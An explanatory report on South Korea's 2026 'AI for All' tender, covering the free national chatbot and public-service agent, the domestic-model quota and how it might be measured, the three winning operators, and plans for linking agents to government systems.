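# South Korea's Tender for a Free National AI Chatbot: What Bidders Had to Offer and How They Were Chosen

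## What the government put out to tender, and why

AI for All (Korean: 모두의 AI, also translated "AI for Everyone") is a South Korean government program to give everyone in the country free, unlimited use of an AI chatbot and an AI helper for dealing with public offices. Private companies are to build and run the services. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which runs the program, opened the tender on 13 July 2026 and said it would choose two or three operators, each a single company or a consortium.

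Every operator has to deliver a public-service agent and a general-purpose chatbot for everyday questions, search and writing. The agent should identify the government services a person is eligible for, notify them in advance and even complete the application, according to the summary of the ministry's statement in MLex's *South Korea unveils plan for free, unlimited homegrown AI chatbot service* (2026). A beta version was planned for late September and both services by the end of the year, according to *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* (Koh, 2026), published on the government's website. Operators also had to propose a specialised agent that draws on their own strengths, as *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯"* (안, 2026) reported from the ministry's briefing for bidders. In return, the government lends them up to 512 advanced processors this year.

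It is not quite clear whether "everyone" includes foreign residents. Koh writes "anyone in the country". The Next Web's *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (2026) refers to citizens in its headline and residents in its first sentence. Korean officials use the word 국민, which ordinarily means the nation's own people. The difference could matter to a foreigner living in Seoul, especially with the agent, since eligibility for benefits often depends on legal status.

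### Four technical terms

Operators of AI for All do not have to train a foundation model, which is a large AI model trained on broad data that can serve as the base for many products. ChatGPT, for instance, is a service built on OpenAI's models. Lee Jong-geun, an official in the ministry's AI policy planning division, told bidders that their job was to build services from existing models, and gave this as one reason a few months might be enough. The ministry runs a separate contest, the independent AI foundation model project, for companies that develop the models.

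Models read and write text in tokens, units that are often shorter than a word. The tokens a model generates are called output tokens. Models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that carry out many calculations at once. The government is lending operators the B200, a GPU from the American company Nvidia. According to Nvidia's own benchmark data, cited in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* (Nam, 2026), one B200 can generate about 10,000 output tokens per second when it runs Llama 3.3, a medium-sized model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). If each user receives 50 tokens per second, one chip can answer about 200 people at once, and a 500-token answer takes ten seconds to arrive. With a much larger model, the same chip could serve far fewer people.

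An AI agent is software in which a model takes steps on a user's behalf as well as answering questions. For example, the ministry wants its public-service agent to describe a grant for young people, as a chatbot would, and then apply for it.

### From national task to tender

The name "AI for All" predates the tender. In September 2025 the government of President Lee Jae Myung set out 123 national tasks. Task 21, assigned to the science ministry, was to make South Korea the country that uses AI best in the world, and it included laying the groundwork for AI for All, according to *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향* (김, 2026), a survey of government support for AI. The task also covered support for independent Korean models, so the government grouped the free service with domestic models from early on. The national action plan for 2026 to 2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026), included among its twelve strategic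 fields an "AI basic society", in which the whole population shares in the benefits of AI.

By June 2026 President Lee was apparently losing patience. *"전 국민 무료" 한국 정부가 내놓는 AI 서비스, 자세히 들여다봤더니* (윤, 2026) relays an account that he asked, in an informal setting, why Korea still had no AI service of its own with tens of millions of users. This is hearsay, but it fits the pace of what followed.

On 13 July Bae Kyung-hoon, deputy prime minister and science minister, presented the program at the national fiscal strategy meeting at Cheong Wa Dae, the presidential office. He said that infrastructure alone would not make the country an AI power, that the important task was the AI basic society, and that every citizen would come to have an AI agent (정, 2026, *'모두의 AI' 프로젝트 본격화…연내 무료 AI 챗봇 서비스 나온다*). He also compared AI with Hangul (the Korean alphabet) and arithmetic, saying that everyone should learn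 and use it without worrying about cost (정, 2026, *연내 무료 국산 AI 챗봇 나온다…'모두의 AI' 사업 착수*). The call for bids went out the same day. Three days later the ministry reported its plans for the rest of the year to the president. The report also described a second stage, in which the ministry wants to develop the chatbot into a personal agent for each citizen from 2027 (정, 2026, *3대 메가 프로젝트 총력, 한국형 챗GPT 올해 나온다*, iNews24).

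The ministry sets policy and NIPA, the National IT Industry Promotion Agency, administers the tender. Lee Myeon-seong, who heads NIPA's task force for AI for All, presented the program to prospective bidders at a meeting in Seoul on 21 July. The two bodies planned to assess the written bids, hear presentations, review the budgets and sign the agreements. Lee Jong-geun told the same meeting that the operators would store and manage users' data and be responsible for leaks or errors, though the government would look closely at how they used the data.

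### The ministry's reasons

According to Koh, the program's two official aims are to reduce reliance on foreign AI services and to narrow the digital divide. The first reflects a worry about depending on foreign companies, which strictly limit use of their free versions and can decide on their own to raise subscription fees or end a service. Kim and Han (2026), in *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too*, likewise describe the program as a way to guarantee access if foreign companies raise prices or restrict use.

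This is a precaution, and Koh names no company that has withdrawn from Korea. 정 of iNews24 gives a more concrete reason for the worry by linking the growing importance of Korean models to American controls on access to AI. A free Korean chatbot would protect people against a loss of access only if it were good enough to replace what they had lost and ran mainly on models that no foreign government or company could switch off. The ministry's requirement that qualifying domestic models make up at least half of the model use partly meets the second condition.

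There is an industrial aim as well. 장 (2026), in *"해외 정부와 다르다"…AI G3 노린 韓, 전국민 무료 AI 내세운 까닭은*, cites the ministry and NIPA for the goal of making Korean models more competitive as services. Until now the state had mostly supplied computing power; here it would also create the demand, and so give Korean developers experience with very large numbers of real users. Lee Seung-hyun, of the AI company Liner, told 장 that letting operators use some foreign models was clever, because Korean developers could make up for early weaknesses in quality while they gathered data and practical knowledge at home. (Liner later joined SK Telecom's bid, so this is not a disinterested opinion.)

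These aims sometimes conflict. If access were the only aim, operators would be free to use whichever model gave the best answers for the money, wherever it came from. Another person in the industry told 장 that it might be cheaper and more effective to put Korean models into the portals and apps people already use than to draw the whole country to a new service. Bae hopes to attract users with the agent. At a press conference on 20 July, Kim and Han report, he put the integration of public services first, which a foreign chatbot cannot easily copy.

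### How many people use AI, and how many pay

The government estimates that about 23 million people in Korea, or 44.5 percent of the population, use generative AI. Fewer than one in ten of them pay for it. Kim and Han put the number of paying users at about 2 million and write that the government intends the free chatbot mainly for the other 21 million. The Next Web, which takes its figures from the bidding documents, puts the number of paying users at 1.8 million.

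Press coverage also uses the figure of 23 million for ChatGPT users alone. The market research firm WiseApp Retail counted 23.45 million monthly users of the ChatGPT app in April 2026, according to Financial News' *One in Two People Use It"... Claude Rises Fast Amid ChatGPT's Dominance* (2026). AFP's *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year* (2026) gives the same firm's estimates for February, when roughly half of a population of 51 million used generative AI apps and nearly 23 million people used ChatGPT. One service cannot have more users than all services together, so the ministry and WiseApp must be counting in different ways. Subtracting one figure from the other therefore would not show how many Koreans use domestic services.

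The app figures better support the argument about dependence. The Next Web lists 23.45 million users for ChatGPT, 8.45 million for Google's Gemini and 2.41 million for Anthropic's Claude. These groups overlap, since one person can use several apps. According to the app analytics company Sensor Tower, cited by 윤, Korea accounts for 5.4 percent of the ChatGPT app's worldwide revenue to date, second only to the United States, but just 1.5 percent of downloads.

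Microsoft's estimate is close to the ministry's. It found that 40.6 percent of people in Korea used generative AI in June 2026, up 3.5 percentage points in a quarter, according to 조 (2026), in *MS "韓 생성형 AI 사용률 40% 첫 돌파…세계 12위로 상승"*. The digital advertising company Incross found much higher use. In its survey of 2,000 people aged 15 to 69, eight in ten used generative AI and about one in four paid for it, as 홍 (2026) reported at the end of October in *국민 10명 중 8명 AI 쓴다...유료 결제는 4명 중 1명꼴*. The survey was more recent and left out children and people over 69, which explains some of the gap in use. The gap in payment is harder to explain. Even if Incross meant one in four users rather than one in four respondents, the share is about three times what the ministry's figures imply. If Incross is closer to the truth, more Koreans already pay for generative AI than the ministry supposed, and an unlimited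 free service could attract many heavy users.

About a third of the population does not use AI at all, according to 장. Ministry statistics in 윤's article show that about 67 percent of internet users use AI services, only about 20 percent use them heavily, and 23 percent have never tried AI. Price cannot be the main thing that keeps most non-users away, because ChatGPT and Gemini already have free versions, and removing a usage limit does little for someone who has never opened a chatbot.

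For this group the form of the service probably matters more. The ministry says it will offer versions for older and disadvantaged people, 윤 notes. *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (Nam, 2026) reported in September that the operators plan to make their agents available by phone call and text message as well as through messaging apps. Alongside the tender, twelve government departments intend to offer AI training to 5.14 million people by the end of the year. The millions who already use free versions would gain a service without limits, provided that the answers are good. They can compare those answers with the ones they already get. *"챗GPT·제미나이에 익숙한데"… 인지도·품질 신뢰에 달렸다* (윤, 2026), published in the newspaper Financial News in October, reported a survey in which most respondents had used ChatGPT and Gemini, but only one in ten knew what AI for All was.

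### What other governments offer

Most governments that provide AI use it for a narrower purpose than South Korea plans to, and 장 gives several examples. Britain's GOV.UK Chat uses official information to answer the public's questions about topics such as welfare, pensions and housing. Singapore's Pair helps civil servants with research and drafting. India has gathered more than 18,000 AI processors and supplies them to startups and research institutions at up to 40 percent below the usual cost. The United States focuses on using AI inside federal agencies, and China on government services and on helping companies get computing power and models. South Korea is backing a general chatbot for the whole population, which 장 calls rare. The Next Web goes further, writing that no other G20 country has yet made AI a public service for all its residents, so South Korea would be the first. It cites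 no source, and the claim depends on what one counts, since GOV.UK Chat is also a public service, though a much more limited one. The claim also rests on a plan, and will hold only if the service launches in full.

### The timetable

Lee Jong-geun conceded in July that the schedule was tight, but the selection kept to it. On 18 August the ministry announced that it had received six bids (서, 2026, *'모두의 AI' SKT·KT·카카오 등 6곳 출사표⋯이달 말 사업자 선정(종합)*). Five bidders passed the document review and were due to give presentations on 27 August, according to Money Today's *A 'Everyone's AI' that everyone can use as easily as Hangul* (2026). The ministry named three operators the next day (김, 2026, *전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다…의미와 남은 과제는*, ZDNet Korea). The beta's start date was the first to change, and by 4 September it was planned for October.

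| Date in 2026 | Step | Done or planned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Call opens | Done | Koh |
| 21 July | Briefing for bidders in Seoul | Done | 안 |
| 11 August, 5 p.m. | Deadline for applications | Done | 안 |
| 18 August | Ministry announces six bids | Done | 서 |
| 27 August | Presentations by five bidders | Planned, as of 24 August | Money Today |
| 28 August | Ministry selects SK Telecom, Kakao and KT | Done | 김 of ZDNet Korea |
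| September | Agreements with the operators | Planned, as of 18 August | 서 |
| October (at first late September) | Beta service | Planned, as of 4 September | Nam |
| By the end of December | Full launch | Planned, as of 4 September | Nam |

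## Meeting the domestic-model requirement

An operator of AI for All can choose its own mix of models, within three limits. At least 50 percent of model use must come from qualifying domestic models, meaning Korean models that meet the criteria of the independent AI foundation model project. At least 30 percent must come from Korean models made by other companies, and no more than 20 percent can come from foreign models. 서 gave all three figures in August, when the ministry announced the bids.

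The ministry wanted operators to use Korean models first and foreign ones as little as possible. Gong Jin-ho, who heads its AI policy planning division, said in July that many people had misread the foreign cap as permission to use foreign models for up to a fifth of the service, according to 이 (2026), in *[현장] 흥행 여부가 성적표…한국형 챗GPT, 이용자 수로 평가한다*. The ministry would accept a foreign model for functions that Korean models cannot easily provide, such as difficult reasoning or multimodal work (tasks that involve images or sound as well as text). A bid with a higher Korean share also earned a higher score, according to 박 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 국산 모델이 원칙·외산은 필요 최소로…10개 컨소 참여 전망*. A bidder who planned to answer everyday questions with a foreign model would therefore have submitted a weak application, even if it stayed under the cap at 18 percent.

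### Whether 50 and 30 add up to 80

Press accounts differ on how the limits combine. 박 writes that the guide for applicants sets a minimum of 80 percent Korean models. The Next Web has other Korean companies covering "at least 30% more", which suggests that the 30 percent is added to the 50. But Lee Jong-geun, the ministry official who took questions at the July briefing, described a case in which the two shares overlap. Asked whether a company without its own model could apply, Lee said that it could, because the 50 percent rule does not mention the bidder's own model. Such a company could use another firm's qualifying model for at least half of the service, which would also meet the 30 percent rule, 안 of iNews24 reported.

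Both accounts can be right. If foreign models supply at most 20 percent, Korean models must supply at least 80 percent, whether or not the 50 and 30 percent shares overlap.

Some examples show how the limits work together. They assume that every Korean model in the mix meets the project's criteria.

| Own Korean / other Korean / foreign (percent) | 50 percent rule | 30 percent rule | Foreign cap | Result |
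|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 | Met (80) | Met (30) | Met | Passes |
| 65 / 15 / 20 | Met (80) | Broken (15) | Met | Fails |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | Met (80) | Met (40) | Met | Passes |
| 70 / 30 / 0 | Met (100) | Met (30) | Met | Passes |
| 0 / 50 / 50 | Met (50) | Met (50) | Broken | Fails |
| 0 / 100 / 0 | Met (100) | Met (100) | Met | Passes |

A company with its own model can use it for at most 70 percent of the service, or 50 percent if it also uses foreign models up to the cap. A company without one could run everything on a single supplier's model, as in the last row. This is slightly odd, since the ministry meant the 30 percent rule to spread the work among more Korean developers.

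Whether the shares can overlap still matters for one kind of mix. Suppose an operator's own model does not qualify, and the operator uses it for 20 percent of the service, another company's qualifying model for 60 percent and a foreign model for 20 percent. On Lee's reading the mix passes, since the 60 percent counts towards both rules. If the 50 and 30 percent shares had to be separate, the operator would need 80 percent where it has 60, and the mix would fail. Lee's reading is probably the safer guide, because he was speaking for the ministry and because, on the stricter reading, his own example would work only for a company that took at least 80 percent of its model use from others.

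It is less clear whether the models in the 30 percent must also meet the project's criteria. Both 서 and 이 mention the criteria only for the 50 percent. Taken literally, that would let an operator combine 50 percent from its own qualifying model with 30 percent from Korean models that do not qualify. The ministry's definition of a Korean model would then be important. A company in Seoul can take a foreign model with freely available weights, train it a little further on Korean text and release it under a Korean name. Such a model would fail the criteria for the 50 percent, but an operator might argue that it counts towards the 30 percent.

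### Whether a consortium partner is another company

The winning bids suggest that a partner's model counts towards the 30 percent. When the winners were chosen, 김 of ZDNet Korea reported that Kakao's service runs on its own model, Kanana, and on LG's K-EXAONE. LG AI Research, which develops K-EXAONE, belongs to Kakao's consortium. KT uses models from its partners Upstage and Motif Technologies. In October, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, promised a finished service for everyday life and work built on the company's Solar model, according to *KT컨소시엄 17개사 한자리에⋯'모두의 AI' 12월 출시 준비 속도* (안, 2026). If partners' models did not count, Kakao and KT would each have to produce 30 percent of their output with models from outside their consortiums.

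This is an inference from who won, and an operator could add an outside model later. But it fits the rule's purpose, because a partner is a separate developer that gains when its model is used. It also fits Lee's remark that a company could get another firm's model through an API (a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's), by downloading an open model, or by agreement.

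Kakao's pairing of Kanana with K-EXAONE also shows how the two rules overlap. If Kanana qualifies, Kakao can divide the work fairly evenly between the models. If it does not, K-EXAONE has to handle at least half of the service, which on Lee's reading would also satisfy the 30 percent rule. SK Telecom has more to arrange because its bid centres on its own model, A.X K2, and at least 30 percent has to come from someone else.

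### What makes a model qualify

The central criterion of the independent AI foundation model project is that the developer trained the model from scratch.

A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with weights, or parameters, that hold no learned information and are usually random numbers. Everything the model learns then comes from that developer's own training. It is quicker and much cheaper to take weights that someone else has already trained and adjust them for a new purpose. A Korean company that did this would have a model that worked well in Korean, but most of the model's abilities would come from the original developer's training. A developer can use a published design and still train from scratch, because a design without trained weights contains no knowledge.

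The ministry applied the criterion strictly in the project's first evaluation, in January 2026. Naver Cloud, a subsidiary of the company behind Korea's largest search portal, had entered a model that handled images as well as text. Its vision encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers the language model can process, used trained weights from Qwen, a model family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Naver Cloud replied that it had built the core of the model itself and chosen a proven outside component for compatibility. The ministry accepted that developers everywhere build on open-source work, but said that for a model to count as independent, they must at least reset the weights and retrain them. It dropped Naver Cloud from the project.

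NC AI, which belongs to the game company NCSoft, was eliminated in the same round, but because its overall score was too low. Asked whether models from eliminated teams could count towards the 50 percent, Lee said that losing a place in the project did not mean failing the independence criteria. Because the number of places was fixed, a team could be eliminated even if its model was fully independent. Lee added that a company could have its model recognised if it judged that the model now met the criteria. Even Naver Cloud could therefore supply a qualifying model if it trained the whole model from scratch. Lee's wording suggests that the company makes the first judgment, though the ministry presumably has the final say.

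NC AI has returned to government-backed AI. It is one of KT's partners, and KT planned to use its technology to generate 3D models at the December launch, according to 김 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 16일 정부 첫 점검…SKT·KT·카카오가 꺼낸 승부수는*.

### The models on offer

The ministry told bidders that they would have enough Korean models to choose from, because the four teams then in the project were publishing their latest versions. LG AI Research was the last to publish, on 31 July, eleven days before the application deadline. *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (서, 2026) compared the four teams' models.

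| Model | Developer | Parameters, total / active (billions) | Longest text it can handle (tokens) | Commercial use by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 750 / 37 | 262,144 | Free, under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 688 / 33 | 262,144 | Free, under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| Motif 3 Beta | Motif Technologies | 314 / 13 | 262,144 | Only with written permission |
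| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 250 / 15 | 1,000,000 | Free, but products must display the Solar name |

All four use a design called mixture of experts, which runs only the parts of the model that suit the input. The parameters in those parts are called active parameters. K-EXAONE 2.0 can therefore store a great deal of knowledge while needing far less calculation per token than its total size suggests.

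Anyone can download the weights of all four models, but a company would have to ask Motif before using Motif 3 Beta in a commercial service. This is presumably a formality for KT, which has Motif as a partner, but it might be harder for a rival operator. A.X K2 and K-EXAONE 2.0 have no such condition, so SK Telecom could meet the 30 percent rule with LG's model even though LG is helping Kakao.

All four are text models, but SK Telecom has also released models for images, audio and speech, and LG has a separate model, EXAONE 4.5, that processes images together with text. An operator that wants to use a foreign model to read photographs would need to explain why these domestic models were not good enough. After the Naver Cloud case, it would also be worth checking whether the image models meet the from-scratch criterion, since developers are most tempted to borrow components for these.

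The ministry planned to reduce the four teams to three in August. According to Lee's account of eliminated teams, this would not reduce the choice of qualifying models.

### What the percentages measure

The 50 percent rule could be measured in several ways. Nam describes it as applying to the "AI models used for the service", which could refer to a simple count. Five Korean models out of ten would then be enough, even if hardly anyone used them. Lee said in July that officials were considering output tokens, a better measure, and 이, reporting from the same briefing, called this the likely choice. The ministry appears not to have published a final decision by early December.

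Whether an operator complies with the 20 percent cap can depend on the unit used to measure the foreign share. Suppose a service receives 100 queries. It sends 90 to Korean models, which produce 300 tokens per answer, and 10 difficult ones to a foreign model, which produces 2,000 tokens per answer. The foreign share is 10 percent of queries but about 43 percent of output tokens, because the Korean models produce 27,000 tokens in total and the foreign model produces 20,000. With answers of these lengths, the operator could send fewer than four queries in a hundred to the foreign model to stay under a cap measured in tokens.

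The lengths are invented, but the pattern is realistic. The ministry accepts foreign models mainly for hard reasoning, which is where models produce the most text. Counting output tokens therefore makes the cap tightest for the use the ministry is most willing to allow.

Much of that text may never reach the user. Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and a chatbot often hides this working or shows only a summary. Suppose 1,600 of the foreign model's 2,000 tokens are hidden reasoning, and the Korean models answer directly. If only visible tokens count, the foreign model has produced 4,000 of 31,000 tokens, or 13 percent, and the operator complies. If hidden tokens also count, the share is 43 percent again. The ministry does not seem to have settled this point either. Counting all tokens would be more natural if the aim is to measure how much work each model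 does, because hidden tokens also take up computing time.

An output-token rule would also reward long-winded Korean models. If the Korean answers in the example grew from 300 tokens to 900, the foreign share would fall from 43 percent to just under 20, and the operator would comply without using the foreign model any less. Using Korean tokens more efficiently would raise the foreign share. KT is building what it calls a token factory, which is meant to pass each request to a suitable Korean model and raise the efficiency of token use by at least 20 percent. If an operator with exactly 80 percent Korean and 20 percent foreign output achieved the same gain on the Korean side only, it would do the same work with a sixth fewer Korean tokens, but its foreign share would rise to about 23 percent, which would break the cap.

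Counting output tokens also creates smaller distortions. Models divide Korean text into tokens differently, so one may use 30 tokens for a sentence and another 40. The count also leaves out input, so a foreign model that processed a long contract and replied "yes" would barely register. Pictures and 3D models, both of which KT wants to offer, have no obvious equivalent in words. Counting queries instead would avoid the padding problem, but a greeting would then count as much as the translation of a whole report. A sensible compromise might be to count all output tokens and report the share separately for different kinds of task, so the ministry could see what the foreign models were used for.

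### Who checks

The government planned to check the shares in two stages, according to 이. During selection, evaluators would judge how a bidder planned to divide the work among models, including how it would rank them by size or ability (tiering) and choose one for each request (routing). For example, a router might send a question about opening hours to a small model and a tax problem to a large one. After the launch, the government would check the actual shares using logs, the service's automatic records of its activity.

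The actual share could differ greatly from the planned one because an operator cannot control what people ask. If the router sent hard problems to foreign models and far more such problems came in than expected, the foreign share would rise. The operator could prevent this by programming the router to switch to Korean models as the service approached the cap, but some users would then get worse answers towards the end of the counting period. It is also unclear how long that period would be, or whether the chatbot and the public-service agent would have to meet the limits separately.

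The plan that 이 describes includes no independent auditor, so the ministry and NIPA would presumably do the checking, using logs that the operators themselves keep. When an operator uses a foreign model through an API, the supplier's bills would provide a useful cross-check on the amount used, since suppliers normally charge by the token. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own chips receives no such bill.

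There is little to audit so far. *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'* (송, 2026) reports that the launch is planned for 15 December and that only people connected with the services were using the beta at the beginning of the month. *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시* (김, 2026) describes all three services as based on Korean models but gives no percentages. Until the public starts using the services, the shares reflect only how the services were designed.

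### The argument over the quota

Supporters of the quota usually point first to the market it creates. The Next Web calls the domestic requirement "a sovereign AI play disguised as a public service" that would guarantee demand for Korean developers and reduce dependence on American and Chinese ones.

But the quota guarantees use, not income. Three of the four models in the table are free for commercial use. If SK Telecom met the 30 percent rule by downloading K-EXAONE 2.0 and running it on its own chips, it would not have to pay LG anything. LG might not learn much from the users either, because the operators keep the data. Lee said the operators could use it to improve their services with users' consent or after removing personal details. The developers who stand to gain most are those inside a winning consortium or those who sell access through an API. This gives small developers a reason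 to prefer a restrictive licence like Motif's, which could work against the ministry's hope that open models will give every bidder a choice.

The other main argument for the quota is independence from foreign suppliers. This is convincing for closed models such as those behind ChatGPT, which users can reach only through the owner's computers, but weaker for foreign models with downloadable weights. Once an operator has copied the weights to a data centre in Korea, no foreign company can simply switch the model off. As the press describes it, the quota treats both kinds of foreign model the same. A defender of the quota could reply that a copy goes out of date, that the owner may keep the next version closed, and that a country that stops training its own models would find it hard to start again. That seems right to me over several years, but it is a more direct argument for funding Korean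 training than for requiring a minimum share of a chatbot's output.

An industry source quoted by 최 and 윤 (2026), in *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건*, adds that AI for All can suit the Korean language and Korean institutions better than global services, and that people can trust it more with their data. Most of this depends on the service rather than the model. An agent has the rules for a housing benefit because someone has connected it to the right records, and personal data is safer if the computers and the company responsible are in Korea. A foreign model running on a Korean operator's own machines could offer much the same protection.

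The main objection is quality. Kim Dong-hwan, who heads the AI company 42Maru, told 김 in August that the services would have to compete head to head with foreign models by December, and that the Korean models were not yet good enough. He based this on benchmarks and a public assessment. For that assessment, according to 안 (2026), the ministry recruited 200 people from their teens to their sixties, in proportion to the population by sex and age, to try the project's four models over four days. The operators also acknowledged that foreign competition was strong. In October, Yoon Hyun-sang of SK Telecom said that the global technology companies were moving so fast that his company was following them. Lee Hong-cheol of KT called foreign services very good, but thought they fell short at getting everyday things done.

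On 1 December, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the cabinet that AI for All had reached 90 percent of the performance of paid foreign AI. He said a service that only matched the free foreign versions would have no appeal, and that the advantage was getting something close to a paid version for free. He did not expect the service to be in its finished form until towards the end of 2027.

The 90 percent figure is hard to interpret because Song's account of the meeting leaves out which test, which foreign product and which of the three services it refers to. Even taken at face value, the gap may be larger than it sounds. If a paid foreign model solved 90 tasks out of 100, a service with 90 percent of its performance would solve 81 and fail 19, nearly twice as many failures. This may hardly matter to someone who wants help with a letter, but it matters more when an agent fills in an application,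 where one wrong answer can spoil the whole form.

The foreign cap lets operators close the gap somewhat by sending the hardest problems to foreign models, but how many they can send depends on whether the cap counts queries or output tokens. With the answer lengths used above, 20 percent of queries would be a generous reserve, while 20 percent of output tokens would cover fewer than four queries in a hundred. Cost adds to the quota's pressure to use domestic models, because an operator that cannot limit free use saves money by sending as much as possible to a small Korean model, even though Nam warns that small models may struggle with complex questions.

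The quota binds only the operators. Users who find the Korean models' answers disappointing can go back to ChatGPT or Gemini. That is a risk for the operators, because the ministry intends to judge them mainly by how many people use their services.

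## Building the chatbot and the public-service agent together

Companies bidding for AI for All had to offer a chatbot and the public-service agent, and propose a specialised agent. The functions in the table come from 안's report on the July briefing for bidders.

| Part | What it has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbot | Answer everyday questions, search for information, write documents | Drafting an email to a landlord |
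| Public-service agent | Find the public services a user needs, notify the user in advance, check eligibility, apply on the user's behalf | Telling a tenant about a rent grant and applying for it |
| Specialised agent | Whatever the bidder proposes | KT's services for education, finance and shopping |

It is not clear how much of an application the agent must handle. 안 describes the eligibility check and the application as goals. In MLex's summary of the ministry's statement, the agent will complete applications, while in Mahoning Matters' *South Korea launches free AI agent project for all citizens* (2026) it will assist with them. An agent that fills in a form but sends the user to a government website to submit it would assist with the application but not complete it. Lee Jong-geun, the ministry official who answered most of the bidders' questions, seemed to expect something modest at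 first. Asked whether 512 GPUs were enough, Lee said they should be more or less enough to link some public functions to a chatbot.

### One grant, step by step

The ministry gives the example of a grant for young people, for which the agent should handle everything from the first information to the application in one go, according to 정 of iNews24. Suppose a grant pays 200,000 won a month towards the rent of people aged 19 to 34 who live apart from their parents and earn less than a set amount. A 26-year-old who has just moved to Daejeon for a first job has never heard of it.

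The agent first has to learn about the tenant's situation, either by asking or by picking up the move and the new job from a conversation about something else. But the ministry also wants the agent to notify people in advance. To mention the grant before the tenant has told it anything, the agent would need a stored profile or continuing access to official records, such as the resident register, where the tenant has just reported a new address.

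Then it looks for grants that fit. This step requires an up-to-date list of programmes, including those run by cities and districts, but no access to anyone's records. Any chatbot that can search the web, including a foreign one, could attempt it.

Checking eligibility is harder. If the agent relies on what the tenant says, it can only conclude that the tenant probably qualifies. For a firm answer, it has to check the rules against the resident register (for age and household), tax or health insurance data (for income) and welfare records (in case the tenant already receives another housing benefit). The various public bodies that hold this information would each have to let the agent look it up, or at least answer yes-or-no questions such as "Does this person earn less than the limit?" Yes-or-no answers would reveal much less about the tenant.

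The tenant has to agree before the agent consults any records, and again before it files anything. The office that pays the grant also needs proof that the applicant is the person named on the form. SK Telecom wants its agent to handle authentication, the application and any payment, according to Money Today's *Just by speaking, you can apply and pay* (2026). Presumably the agent would start the identity check and the tenant would confirm it on a phone, because an agent that could prove people's identity without their involvement would attract fraudsters.

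To file the application, the agent fills in the form, attaches documents such as a resident registration certificate and sends everything to the office. It must therefore be able to write to the office's system as well as read from it. Otherwise it can prepare the application, but the tenant has to submit it.

Every step except the search for grants depends at least partly on government systems, most of which the science ministry does not run. The Ministry of the Interior and Safety is responsible for the two most important: Government24, the main website for certificates and applications, and the Citizen Secretary, which sends people official notices. Kim and Han report that AI for All will work with the Citizen Secretary to issue certificates in the chat window. Users should also be able to book public facilities, get scholarship recommendations and apply for welfare benefits there.

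### What the government planned for December and for 2027

A month before the launch, the government still had no common rule on how much public data and how many administrative systems a private company's AI could access, according to a person in the industry who spoke to Financial News. Public bodies said they could not give private operators access to all their records, and existing laws set different conditions for different kinds of data and purposes. The government intended to settle the question between the closed beta and the official launch, which left the operators very little time to build on its decision.

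On 1 December, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon nevertheless told the cabinet that the services would include agent functions that connect with government systems, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). Helping people obtain certificates is the most likely of these functions, and in November SK Telecom was working on a link to Government24 for this purpose. Certificates are a sensible place to start because the agent has to confirm who the user is and fetch a document from one system, without judging whether the user qualifies for anything.

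The interior ministry has been working on the same task itself. In June it announced an agent that would issue certificates in response to spoken requests from around the end of the year (최, 2026, *“등본 줘” 말 한마디면 끝…대화만으로 민원 해결하는 'AI 에이전트' 도입*). The announcement followed a pilot of about three months, AI Government24, with 28.48 million cumulative users. That is more than half the population, so the figure presumably counts many people more than once. Kakao also has practical experience, having launched a pilot with the ministry that lets people book public facilities and obtain electronic certificates in its messaging app, KakaoTalk (The Asia Business Daily, *Kakao Unveils 'AI National Secretary'... Issue Electronic Certificates via KakaoTalk*).

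The interior ministry plans to combine Government24, the Citizen Secretary and a service that alerts people to benefits into an "AI Citizen Secretary" for 2027. It would offer personalised help in one place, according to 박 (2026) in *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담…2027년 ‘AI국민비서’ 도입*.

| Function | Planned for | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Information about grants and applications for them in one go | End of 2026 | 정 |
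| Agent functions connected with government systems | 15 December 2026 | The Korea Herald |
| Certificates through Government24 (SK Telecom) | In preparation in November, with the official launch due in December | Financial News |
| The interior ministry's own voice agent for certificates | Around the end of 2026 | 최 |
| AI Citizen Secretary | 2027 | 박 |
| A personal AI agent for every citizen | From 2027 | 정 |

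Given the access rules as they stood in November, a user in December will probably be able to ask about the rent grant and perhaps obtain the certificate for it. An agent that checks income with one public body and files the application with another seems more likely to come later.

The AI Citizen Secretary could save the operators a lot of work if it also became their shared gateway to public bodies' data. If three operators each needed data from 20 public bodies, connecting them directly would take 60 links. A gateway would take 23, one for each operator and one for each public body. It is unclear whether the interior ministry will offer such a gateway, or whether its own agent will compete with the three services for the same users.

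The December services already include agents, but the personal agent in the last row of the table, planned from 2027, is meant to be easier to reach and use than the chatbot. The slogan is "one person, one agent", which also appears in a report on the July briefing by 김 (2026), *'모두의 AI' 본격 시동···"전 국민 '1인 1에이전트' 시대 만들 것"*. A personal agent would presumably remember its user. If the tenant in Daejeon had once asked about the grant but earned too much to qualify, the agent could tell them when their income fell below the limit. The government has set aside money for this stage, including 50 billion won to expand agents in 2027, according to Han and Shin (2026), in *Government to Invest 250 Billion Won in 'AI for All' Next Year*.

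### Why the ministry wanted both

Bae's main reason was competition with foreign services. When he put public-service agents first in July, he told reporters that users who already pay for a foreign service would switch only to something better, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune (2026). In September he said that AI for All would fail if it did not clearly differ from foreign AI, Money Today (2026) reported.

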